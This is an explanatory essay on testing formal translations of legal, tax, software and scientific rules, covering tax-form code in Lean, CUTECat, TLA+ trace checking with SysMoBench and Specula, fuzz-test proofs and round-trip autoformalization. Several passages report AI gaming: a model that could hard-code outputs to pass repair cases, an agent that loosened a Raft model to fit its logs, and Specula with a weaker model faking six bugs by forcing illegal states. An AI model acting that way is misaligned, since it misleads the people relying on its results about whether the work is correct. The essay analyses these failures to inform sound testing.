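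Even the second translation is not entirely neutral, because someone has to define what the input means. If the definition is "the length of the notice was reasonable for an inspection", the person answering cannot consider the leak. The program also doesn't specify who answers, and a landlord answering the question would probably judge her own notice reasonable.

In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) tried the input approach on a real statute. Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed creditors, such as a director's purchase of the company car shortly before the bankruptcy. The researchers wrote the rule in Catala by hand, with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. They left three judgements to language models as yes-or-no inputs: whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed the creditors,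 and whether the parties knew or should have known that it would. The models answered after reading similar cases from a collection of 846 court decisions.

On ten test cases, too few for a reliable accuracy rate, the system handled most requirements reasonably well but struggled with the knowledge requirement. This is understandable because the Dutch Supreme Court's test for knowledge is whether bankruptcy and a deficit were foreseeable with "a reasonable degree of probability", which explains one open-textured term with another. The hand-written part also required interpretation. The Act presumes knowledge for certain transactions in the year before the bankruptcy, so the researchers had to decide which date falls one year before 29 February, and they chose 28 February.

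Bae's study of Korean law also shows that a rule can have two readings even if none of its words are vague. A 2014 decree let certain companies keep their status as small or medium-sized enterprises until 31 March 2018. Lawyers can read it as either allowing or excluding a three-year grace period after that date for companies that were still too large. Bae had to choose one reading to write the program. The choice affected the result in 189 cases, and the companies' annual reports matched Bae's reading in 130 of them, which supports it but doesn't settle the question.

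Heydari and Leowald expect less doubt to remain as courts decide more cases. They draw on the philosopher John Horty, who describes precedent as a ranking of reasons. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The ruling ranks danger above recreation, so a later court must treat an equally dangerous motor scooter the same way. It does not settle how to treat an ambulance, because the first court never considered emergencies. A formal model could include such rankings and leave only the undecided cases to a person.

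But precedents can be overturned, as one of their own examples shows. A US appeals court held that a dredge was not a "vessel", treating the question as settled by an earlier decision about a similar platform, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. A formal model that faithfully encoded the earlier decision would have given the wrong answer.

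## Testing formal legal rules against worked cases

Anyone can test a formal tax rule on a worked case, meaning a taxpayer whose bill someone has already calculated. Worked cases can expose mistakes that are easy to miss when reading code, like the reversed ≤ sign that several law students overlooked in a Catala program. They can also guide a language model writing the rules, because each wrong result shows it something to fix. *Law And Order*, from October 2026, describes using worked cases for both purposes on 26 American tax forms.

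### One function for each cell

A tax form is a list of numbered cells. Taxpayers enter some of the values, such as wages, and compute the rest by following printed instructions. In *Law And Order*, each computed cell becomes one Lean function, and the 26 forms (14 federal and 12 from states) need 1,019 of them. The method has five steps:

1. A conventional program extracts the cells from the form's PDF, and the system creates an empty function for each computed cell.
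2. A language model fills in the functions from the official instructions.
3. The system runs the code on a repair set of completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compares every cell with the expected value.
4. If any cells differ, the model gets the first wrong one with its instruction and rewrites that function, leaving the others alone. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until everything matches, for at most 20 rounds.
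5. The researchers freeze the code and run it once on held-out returns, which played no part in the repairs.

One cell limits the deduction for state and local taxes. Slightly simplified, its function for 2025 is:

```lean
def stateTaxDeduction (paid income : Float) (separate : Bool) : Float :=
  let cap    : Float := if separate then 20000 else 40000
  let start  : Float := if separate then 250000 else 500000
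  let lowest : Float := if separate then 5000 else 10000
  let reduced := cap - 0.30 * max 0 (income - start)
  min paid (max reduced lowest)
```

`separate` is true for married people who file separately. For example, a single taxpayer with an income of $550,000 is $50,000 over the point where the cap starts to fall. Her cap falls by 30% of that $50,000, from $40,000 to $25,000, so she can deduct $25,000 of the $45,000 she paid in state and local taxes.

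Checking every cell, not just the final tax, makes errors easier to locate, since some cells depend on a chain of 30 calculations. It can also reveal errors that cancel out. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) describes a return with $1,222 of interest and a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the penalty from the interest and reported $10 of taxable interest, although the form requires the full $1,222 in one cell and the penalty in another. If a program made this mistake and also left the penalty cell empty, its figure for overall income would still be right.

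The held-out returns are needed because a model that keeps revising its code can pass the repair cases without getting the rule right. For example, it could write a function that outputs $25,000 whenever the income is $550,000, an error that new cases would expose.

Forms are much easier to formalise than statutes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) writes them for ordinary taxpayers and reissues each form with its instructions every year, so a translator doesn't have to piece together amendments and cross-references. Officials have also done much of the interpretation already. The instructions even settle details that people would get wrong if they knew only the tax rates. In an example from Bock and colleagues, a head of household has a taxable income of $26,000. Applying the rates of 10% and 12% gives a tax of $2,789, but the instructions require people with incomes below $100,000 to use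 a printed table, which gives $2,792. (The table has one figure for all incomes from $26,000 to $26,050, calculated at the midpoint.)

IRS forms carry less legal authority than statutes. If the IRS misread the law when it wrote a form, a faithful translation of it would contain the same mistake.

### The comparison behind the 100%

The main result of *Law And Order* is that its method got 100% of the held-out returns right, while the most advanced language model alone got 66%. For six of the seven models tested, the table gives the share of 2025 tax year returns that had no wrong cells. "Self-debugging" means the model revises its whole program after seeing the results of running it.

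| Model | Direct answer with web search | Single translation | Self-debugging | *Law And Order* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not reported | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |

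The 66% is GPT-6's score when it worked out each return without writing a program. The comparison is therefore good evidence for having GPT-6 translate the forms into code, but little evidence about the repair method. After translating the forms once, GPT-6 got 95% of the 2025 returns and 100% of the 2024 returns right.

Self-debugging did better than repairing one cell at a time for Opus, Fable and Kimi, so the cell-by-cell method is not clearly better. GPT-5.5 gained a great deal from the cell-by-cell method on the 2025 forms, but on the 2024 forms it scored only 35.3% with it, compared with 72.5% with self-debugging. It had mistranslated the refund cell, so every return with a refund failed even though 91.4% of all cells were right. Self-debugging can also lower a model's score. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6 scored 86.3% with self-debugging, less than with a single translation.

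The number of returns behind these scores is uncertain. *Law And Order* reports 51, which fits the 2024 percentages, but no whole number of returns out of 51 gives 95% or 66%. The 2025 scores for programs fit 40 returns and those for direct answers fit 50, so the main comparison, between programs and direct answers, may use different sets of returns.

The repair stage was not completely separate from the test either. The repair prompt mentions that the reference code rounds to whole dollars only when an input comes from TaxCalcBench, the source of the held-out returns. This revealed a convention of the test set to the model, though not any answers.

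### Where the held-out returns came from

TaxCalcBench is a set of 51 invented returns for the 2024 tax year from Column Tax, a tax software company. *Law And Order* credits them to certified public accountants. Bock and colleagues, who work at Column Tax, write that the company's tax software analysts created the returns to test its own program, which also verified the answers. The returns cover fairly simple situations, with income from wages, self-employment and investments, and common credits such as those for children.

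Bock and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, computed 32% of the returns correctly. Allowing an error of up to $5 on each line raised this to 52%, largely because models often used the tax rates instead of the table. The scoring compares only the most important lines of the main federal form.

The two papers also disagree about whether the set includes state returns. *Law And Order* says it does, but Bock and colleagues say that all 51 returns are federal. If they are right and the researchers added no state returns, the final test never ran the state forms, which account for 720 of the 1,019 functions.

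Every return in the set includes all the facts needed to calculate it, but real taxpayers rarely provide them all at first. DAPLab's *TaxBench* (2026), a benchmark still in development at Columbia University, is meant to test whether an AI agent also asks for missing information.

### Branches that no return reached

Even a perfect score is evidence only about the code that ran. A return covers a cell if it makes that cell's function run, and it covers a branch if it makes the function take a particular alternative, such as the amounts for people who file separately. The return of a single taxpayer with an income of $80,000 and $6,000 of state taxes would cover the function above, but she would deduct $6,000 whether the code reduced the cap by 30%, by 3% or not at all.

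For 2024, the repair set had at most two returns per form and covered 94.6% of cells but only 44.0% of branches. The test set covered 98.6% of cells and 73.1% of branches. The other 26.9% of branches never ran in the final test, so mistakes in them could not have affected the score.

The researchers drew a random sample of 50 cells and had Claude Code, a coding agent, compare the functions Claude Opus 5.5 had written with a reference version in Lean. Claude Code proved that 43 pairs were equivalent for every possible input. For each of the other seven, it found an input on which the two functions gave different results.

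Six of the seven differences were errors by Opus. On the Virginia form, for instance, Opus looked up a date of birth under the label "SpouseDOB", while the data used "SpouseDOB:" with a colon, so it never treated a spouse as old enough for the exemption that starts at 65. The seventh was an error in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 although the instructions specify $200,000.

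Six of the 50 functions (12%) were faulty, yet Opus's code produced the right value for about 98% of cells on the test returns. The figures differ because a function can be wrong only for certain taxpayers, such as Virginians with older spouses. This is also why testing on a handful of ordinary returns can miss so many errors. Even the proofs would have missed an error that Opus shared with the reference, such as the $400,000 benefit.

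### How much 51 passes prove

Suppose a program gets a fraction p of all returns wrong. The probability that 51 randomly chosen returns all pass is (1 − p)⁵¹, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.7%. So if a program passes all 51, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 5.7%. With 40 returns, the bound is 7.2%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 returns, all of them passing.

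*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 72 million Americans prepared their taxes without professional help in 2020. If all of them used a program that failed even 1% of the time, over 720,000 returns would be wrong.

Even the 5.7% bound holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the returns people file. TaxCalcBench is not a random sample, because its analysts chose which situations to include. Bock and colleagues list three filing statuses: single, married filing jointly and head of household. A program that miscalculated every return from a married person filing separately could therefore score 100% on a test set limited to those statuses, however many returns the set contained.

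### Generating a case for every branch

Software can find inputs that reach the missing branches. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) presents a tool that does this for rules written in Catala and illustrates it with a simple income tax. The normal rate is 20%, but households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%.

The tool starts with any household, such as one with an income of $50,000 and no children, and runs the program. It records the conditions that led to the result, here that the income is above $10,000 and that there are fewer than three children. It then reverses one condition, asks an SMT solver for a household that fits, and runs the program again. It continues until no untried combination is possible:

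| Household | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000, no children | none | 20% |
| $50,000, three children | large family | 15% |
| $8,000, no children | low income | 10% |
| $8,000, three children | both | error |

The last household exposes a gap in the rules, which do not specify which exception takes priority.

Goutagny and colleagues ran CUTECat on a Catala version of the French housing benefits for tenants, part of a file of nearly 20,000 lines including the legal text. The tool generated 186,390 cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes. In a separate test on a restricted version of the benefits, they planted one error in each of 20 copies of the program. The tool found all 20, taking about half a second on average. They planted only errors that made the program stop, either because two exceptions conflicted or because no rule applied.

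CUTECat generates inputs but not the correct answers, so it cannot detect a wrong amount. If an official took ten minutes to work out each of the 186,390 benefits by hand, they would need about 31,000 hours, or more than 15 years of full-time work. The tool tries to make cases easier to check by choosing round sums, such as $11,000 instead of $10,000.01, but these can miss errors at a threshold. If the threshold were $10,000 and a programmer wrote < where the law requires ≤, the code would differ from the law only for a household earning exactly $10,000.

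CUTECat also generates its cases from the code, not from the law. If a translator forgot the exception for large families, the program would have no branch for it, and CUTECat could cover every branch without trying a household with three children. Some generated cases are impossible. The French cases included overseas households in housing zone 3, but as far as the researchers know, all overseas territories are in zone 2. A lawyer would have to supply such facts before the tool could exclude these cases.

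### Comparing similar taxpayers

Testers can sometimes check software without knowing the right answer by testing whether two of its outputs relate as they should. A program that computes sines, for example, must give the same result for x and x + 2π. This approach, called metamorphic testing, suits tax software because the law often determines how two similar people's tax bills should compare. If two taxpayers differ only in that one is blind, the blind taxpayer must not owe more.

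Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues worked with legal and tax experts to write 16 such relations, and used them to test the versions of OpenTaxSolver for tax years 2018 to 2021. One relation concerns the earned income tax credit, for people on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, a couple filing jointly with an income above $56,844 could not receive the credit, so claiming it should not change their refund. The researchers' tool generated more than 18,000 test cases for this relation in 15 minutes, and the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver failed every one. Other failures appeared when the refund was close to zero.

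*Law And Order* took its repair cases from later versions and doesn't report how many errors remain. Still, if a completed return in the repair set is wrong, the repair loop will prompt the model to change a correct function to match the error.

A tax program can pass a test that compares two taxpayers and still compute the wrong tax for both. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a single filer pays 10% on the first $11,600 of taxable income and 12% on the next part. On $20,000, the tax is $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168. A faulty program that charged 12% on everything would give $2,400, but it would still pass a test that people with higher incomes never owe less.

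To catch this, Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues compare changes in tax among three or more taxpayers. Raising income from $10,000 to $11,000 should add $100 of tax, while raising it from $12,000 to $13,000 should add $120. The faulty program adds $120 both times, so requiring the second increase to be larger would expose the error. But the formula they print is too weak, because it requires only that two rates of increase differ by less than 0.12. The faulty program's rates differ by 0, so it passes. They also describe a test for a jump in the rate at each threshold, which would work.

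In their system, language models write both the tax software and the relations. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it had a worst-case pass rate of 45% on complex tasks, compared with 9–15% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 working alone. These models are all old now, and better ones should write better relations. But a program that used last year's thresholds throughout could still satisfy every relation that doesn't mention a specific amount.

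### Statutes and decided cases

Researchers have also compiled worked cases for statutes. The SARA dataset has 100 questions about how much federal tax someone owes and 276 about whether a claim, such as "Alice's exemption for 2015 is $4,000", follows from the statute. Its original version included the tax rules in Prolog. *DeonticBench* has the same kinds of question but doesn't include the translated rules, so a model has to translate the relevant ones itself for each case. The benchmark also covers airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals, and has 6,232 tasks in total.

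OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, had the best score on the 35 hardest SARA calculations, at 44.4%. Putting solved examples in the prompt reduced that score to 15.2%, but raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5% to 90.8%. Many failures were programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on the hard tasks when models look up parts of the statute as they need them, although weaker models often did worse on calculations this way.

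These scores are not comparable with those for tax forms, because a program in *DeonticBench* has to answer only one question, while the code in *Law And Order* has to handle every return.

Court and tribunal decisions are attractive as worked cases because the answer comes from someone with the authority to give it. *DeonticBench* uses 242 decisions by a US immigration appeals office, half accepting the appeal and half dismissing it. The original decisions include reasoning that gives away the outcome, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini extract the facts, and people revised the result. On the 28 hardest appeals, GPT-5.1 scored 71.5 out of 100 when it answered directly and 61 to 66 when it wrote Prolog, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

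Decided cases make a biased test, however. The facts come from a document written to justify the decision, so they may omit whatever the office considered irrelevant. Half the cases in the test set were acceptances, but only 20.1% of the 6,483 usable appeals were accepted, so accuracy on the test set may not carry over to ordinary appeals. The researchers also counted a case as accepted if the office sent it back for another decision, although the applicant might still lose.

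### Who supplies the right answer

Bock and colleagues point out that the IRS has no tax program of its own and publishes no answer key, so each software company has to work out the correct results itself. The expected values in TaxCalcBench are Column Tax's interpretation of the instructions. Nobody would dispute this interpretation for most simple returns, but a program that repeated a misreading by the company would pass, which is the problem Bae raised.

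Some cases have no correct answer. CUTECat's analysis of the French housing benefits found that two rules conflict for people who rent a room in a shared flat and also share the bedroom. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the relevant authorities about it, but they considered the situation unlikely and gave no interpretation. A formal model that stops with an error here represents the law better than one that calculates a benefit, and a test that specifies any amount as the correct result would be wrong.

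In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a language model grades answers to 193 questions against a list of requirements rather than a single figure. An answer loses up to 30% of its score if its citations don't lead to real, authoritative documents. This method could give credit for a well-supported position on a disputed point, but whoever writes the requirements still decides which positions are acceptable.

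A court can settle a tax dispute for the parties, but often only years after they had to file, and until then taxpayers bear the risk of filing incorrectly. In *Langley v. Commissioner* (2013), the US Tax Court held that misusing tax software, even by accident, is no defence against a penalty for an inaccurate return.

The right answer to a case can also change from one tax year to the next. Married people who filed separately could not claim the earned income tax credit in 2020 but could in 2021, so Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues had to rewrite one of their relations for the new year. A worked case therefore needs a record of the tax year and of the legal authority for its answer. Without that record, a tester who sees a mismatch cannot tell whether to correct the program or the case.

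## Testing scientific and engineering models against recorded behaviour

Engineers and scientists have no answer key for a database or a living cell, but they can test a formal model of how one works against records of its behaviour. A database can log each step it takes, a biologist can measure concentrations in a cell, and a published paper contains curves that a rebuilt simulation should reproduce.

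Records are less useful for testing a formal rule about what ought to happen. A recording of a busy road will include people driving too fast, but that doesn't show that a formal speed limit is wrong.

### Checking a formal model against a log

Engineers usually test a formal model of software by trace checking. They add logging statements to the program, run it, and check whether the model allows the logged sequence of steps (the trace). Many write the model in TLA+, a language that extends temporal logic. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use TLA+ to check critical systems.

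A TLA+ model lists the variables that make up a system's state, their starting values and the actions that can change them. This example describes a lock, which should let only one thread at a time use some data (a thread is one of several parts of a program running at once):

```
Acquire(t) ==
  /\ holders = {}
  /\ holders' = holders \union {t}
Release(t) ==
  /\ t \in holders
  /\ holders' = holders \ {t}
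```

The sign `/\` means "and", and `holders'` is the set of threads holding the lock after the step. The set starts empty. A thread can acquire the lock only if no thread holds it, and must hold the lock to release it.

Suppose the log shows thread 1 acquiring the lock, thread 1 releasing it, and thread 2 acquiring it. The checker matches each entry with an action, and all three steps are possible, so the log passes. It would also pass if the translator had wrongly added a rule that no thread may acquire the lock twice in a row. Only a log in which a thread acquires the lock twice in a row would expose that mistake.

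Checking a formal model against logs cannot reveal that the model is too permissive. Without the line `holders = {}`, the model would let several threads hold the lock at once. A working lock never allows this, so all its logs would still pass. A model checker, which explores every state the formal model can reach, would find the fault, but only if someone had specified that at most one thread may hold the lock at a time.

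### Scores on real systems

The benchmark SysMoBench tests how well language models can write such descriptions. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, chose eleven real systems with between 175 and 5,360 lines of code, and gave each formal model four scores:

- **Syntax:** whether a parser accepts it, with half marks if only its separate actions pass.
- **Execution:** the share of its actions that the model checker can run without an error.
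- **Conformance:** the share of the program's logged actions that it reproduces without a mismatch.
- **Properties:** the share of a list of required properties that hold in it.

The same team reran the benchmark in 2026 with 11 newer language models and described the results in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers. Members of the team have also developed Specula, an agent that specialises in TLA+. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8 for both.

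| Test | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, a simple lock | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Etcd's Raft code | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Leading models in the 2026 rerun | mostly near 100% | 30–92% | about 46% on average | about 41% on average |
| Claude Code | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
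| Specula | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last three rows cover five systems outside the original eleven, so those rows are comparable only with one another. According to the SIGOPS article, Specula also gets full marks for conformance and properties on the benchmark's own systems.

Etcd is a database that uses Raft, a method for keeping copies of a log consistent across several servers. When the team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd's code, the result was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little specific to Etcd. It still looked polished and passed the first two tests.

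Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper, another system for coordinating servers, was too permissive in one respect and too strict in another. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Sonnet's model kept the old votes as well, so it reached states that the real system never enters. Its servers also rejected any message from a later voting round than their own, whereas a real server routinely moves to the later round and then processes the message.

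A high score for properties means little by itself. Sonnet 4's formal model of Etcd satisfied 69% of the properties but reproduced only 8% of the logged actions. Many of the properties require that something bad never happens, and a formal model that does very little can easily satisfy them. In the original tests, formal models written by language models violated 8.3% of these properties, compared with 41.9% of those requiring that something good eventually happens.

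### Repairs that fit the log too closely

An agent can revise a formal model until it passes every recorded log and still make it less accurate. Specula's developers found this with the Raft code in Kudu, a database. In Raft, servers called followers copy entries from a leader's log. The agent's first model could not replay one of the recorded logs, so the agent changed the model to make followers overwrite the end of their log whenever a message arrived. The model then passed, but under the new rule a message delayed in the network could delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Under the correct rule, followers delete entries only when they conflict with the leader's.

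Specula caught the mistake because it also runs a model checker to test that servers never disagree about committed entries. Checking such properties finds formal models that permit something the program must never do, while checking against the logs finds models that forbid something the program does.

The properties can also be wrong for a given system. A standard property for Raft is that committed entries are already in permanent storage, but the database MongoDB deliberately gives up this guarantee in some configurations to run faster. Specula therefore looks for evidence of each property in the system's own code, documentation and history.

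When the model checker finds a violation, Specula tries to reproduce the failure in the real program. About 48% of the violations that reached this stage were real bugs. In another 49%, the evidence showed that the formal model or the property was wrong. The formal models had already passed the trace checks by then, so comparing them with the logs had evidently missed many mistakes.

The whole process has found 249 bugs in 48 systems. The developers have reported 89 of them, and the maintainers have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock in GCC's libgomp, a widely used library for running programs on several processors. It had gone unnoticed for at least five years. The deadlock occurs only if an outside thread finishes a task after all the other threads have started waiting. Ordinary tests rarely produce that order of events, but a model checker tries every order.

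On the five systems in the table, Specula found 62 bugs. Claude Code found two, although it scored 81% overall on SysMoBench, because its formal models often omitted the behaviour in which the bugs occurred. Specula was more expensive, at about $51 per component, and depended on a strong language model. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs, and in six other cases it faked a bug by putting the running program into an illegal state.

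An inaccurate formal model can still help find bugs, because a failure in the real program is real however the agent found it. In *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), two employees of a verification company discuss an example from Anthropic, where Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but point out that it does not prove the code correct. When a model checker finds no violation, this shows that the program is safe only if the formal model includes everything relevant that the program can do.

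### Scoring a specification on right and wrong outputs

Many specifications describe a program's result but not its internal steps. Two scores measure how well such a specification captures what the user wants. The acceptance score is the share of correct outputs that the specification accepts, and the rejection score is the share of deliberately wrong outputs that it rejects.

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. The correct output for the list 3, 1, 2 is 1, 2, 3, and for 2, 1, 2 it is 1, 2, 2. For the first list, a tester also writes four wrong outputs: the empty list; 1, 2; 3, 1, 2; and 2, 1, 3. Here are the scores of three specifications:

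| Specification | Acceptance | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Each number is larger than the one before, and every number appears as often as in the input | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| The output is in ascending order, and every number appears as often as in the input | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

The first specification accepts the empty list and the list 1, 2 because both are in order, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The second specification is too strict because it rejects the correct output 1, 2, 2.

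A perfect score depends on which wrong outputs the tester thought of. A fourth specification might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain every number that appears in the input and no others. It would also score 2 of 2 and 4 of 4, but for the input 2, 1, 2 it would accept the output 1, 2, which is missing one of the 2s.

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2024), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues applied this idea to postconditions written by language models. A postcondition is a condition that a function's result must satisfy. The models wrote postconditions from descriptions of functions, and the researchers tested whether the postconditions held for correct code and failed for faulty code. The postconditions caught 64 past bugs from real Java projects.

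That method requires running the specification, which is impossible if it refers to, say, every whole number. Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) therefore uses a program verifier to determine whether a specification allows a given output. On a set of simple programming problems, the scores agreed closely with human judgements and exposed some mistakes in those judgements.

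### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Existing tests can also supply the specification for a proof. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary data to a software library. Another program, the fuzzer, runs the test on huge numbers of inputs and looks for crashes. It cannot try every input, since trying all those of just ten bytes would take about 38 million years at a billion inputs a second.

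Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem to replace the sampling in fuzz tests with proof. Anthropic and Theorem turned fuzz tests for open-source libraries into formal statements, and Claude proved them in the proof assistant Rocq. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that all 123 libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

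EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the clearest account of what the proofs cover. For each of 239 test programs, Claude proved that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (an assertion is a condition the programmer has written into the code). The proofs apply to compiled code for RISC-V, a family of processors. They assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of how Linux behaves.

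The guarantee therefore doesn't cover functions that the test programs never call, or several threads using a library at once. If Claude had to fix bugs before completing the proof, the guarantee applies to the repaired version of the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of reserved memory) in the XML library libexpat.

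These specifications would accept every correct library, but their rejection score could be low. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would never crash, so it would pass unless the fuzz test checked the result. Such mistakes are common in practice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs in a program's logic rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

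Specifications can cover much more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the compression format zlib follows the format's published standard. The proofs about Signal's code establish properties such as authentication. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), these proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

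Testing remains useful after a proof because it runs the real program, including the parts that the proof assumes are correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that the verified program ran on.

### Rebuilding simulations from published papers

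In systems biology, researchers simulate processes in cells using equations for how the amounts of substances change. A paper usually includes the equations, their parameter values and some of the resulting curves. Someone who rebuilds the simulation from the paper can check its output against those curves.

In *Reproducibility in Systems Biology Modelling* (2021), Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues tried to reproduce 455 published models. They could not reproduce 49% from the information in the papers. Trial-and-error corrections or help from the original authors made 12% of the 455 reproducible, but the other 37% still could not be reproduced. The usual reasons were missing parameter values, missing starting amounts and inconsistent equations.

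A language model that translates a paper into a formal model can copy the printed equations but not a number that the paper omits. It could search for a value that reproduces a published curve, but that value might compensate for a mistake elsewhere in the translation. Testing the model on other published curves that were not used in the search would make such a mistake easier to detect.

Matching every curve would show only that the translation agrees with the original simulation. Testing the simulation against real cells requires measurements, and a simulation with a wrong equation can still fit those measurements well.

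Suppose a cell takes up sugar through a limited number of channels, so uptake levels off as the channels fill. At concentration S, the true rate of uptake is 10S/(5 + S). A modeller who overlooks the limit assumes that the rate is proportional to S, and fits the formula 1.9S to measurements at low concentrations:

| Concentration | True rate | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.190 |
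| 0.2 | 0.385 | 0.380 |
| 0.3 | 0.566 | 0.570 |
| 50 | 9.09 | 95.0 |

In the first three rows, the formula is within about 3% of the true rate, so measurements with an error of 5% cannot show that it is wrong. At a concentration of 50, the formula is wrong by a factor of more than ten, much as the pendulum formula fails for wide swings. A single measurement there would show that the formula is wrong, while more measurements at low concentrations would help little unless they were far more precise.

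Unlike a proof about the formula, measurements are about the real cell, but they cover only the conditions in which someone took them.

### Traffic rules and recorded driving

Traffic rules differ from these simulations because drivers can break them. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated motorway rules into temporal logic by hand, using German traffic law, an international convention and court decisions. They then evaluated the formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

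Drivers must keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. A simple formula for this rule would require a safe gap at every moment. If a car cuts in ten metres ahead of a lorry, the lorry immediately violates the formula, although its driver has done nothing wrong. A better formula would give the lorry driver a few seconds to restore the gap.

A recording can show that a driver violated the formula but not whether the driver or the formula is at fault, so someone who knows the law has to examine the violation and decide. Changing the formula until nobody in the recording violates it would be a mistake, because the formula would then permit common offences.

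A formula can also pass vacuously. If no ambulance appears in the recording, a formula that requires drivers to block ambulances will pass, and so will one that requires them to make way.

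## Checking a translation when no correct answers are available

Most rules come without worked cases, and a recording cannot be used to determine what a rule requires. Translators can instead formalise the same text more than once and use a solver to compare the results. If the versions differ, at least one is wrong, but it is harder to know how much to conclude from agreement.

### The round-trip check

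Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that needs only the original text:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates this English into a second formula, without seeing the first.
4. An SMT solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the check passes.

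Take the rule "A vehicle facing a red light must stop, unless it is an emergency vehicle answering a call." Suppose step 1 gives this formula, for every vehicle v:

(FacesRed(v) ∧ ¬OnCall(v)) → Stops(v)

Suppose step 2 then leaves out the exception and produces "A vehicle facing a red light must stop." Step 3 turns this into:

FacesRed(v) → Stops(v)

The solver finds an ambulance on a call that faces a red light and doesn't stop. The first formula allows this and the second forbids it, so the check fails. Yet the first formula, the one people would use, was right. The outcome depends on which step drops the exception:

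| Step that drops the exception | First formula | Second formula | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | right | passes |
| Step 1 | wrong | wrong | passes |
| Step 2 | right | wrong | fails |
| Step 3 | right | wrong | fails |

If step 1 drops the exception, step 2 accurately describes a formula that lacks it, and step 3 repeats the omission, because neither later step uses the original rule. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore call agreement necessary but not sufficient. The formulas are always equivalent when all three steps are faithful, but they can also be equivalent when step 1 is not. An assumption added in step 1 can go undetected in the same way, and Wang and colleagues note that the check doesn't settle which unstated assumptions are justified.

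The result still gives some information about step 1, because step 3 is the same kind of task. If the model gets a rule wrong once, it is likely to get it wrong again, perhaps in a different way.

### 227 Texas rules

Amrollahi and colleagues tried the check on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, which covers hunting and fishing. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated both sets, using a fixed schema for each. When the check failed, a diagnosing model took the rule, both formulas and the intermediate English text, and identified the first faulty step. The translating model then redid that step and any later ones, for up to three rounds. The table gives the share of rules that passed.

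| Rules | Translator | Diagnosing model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% |
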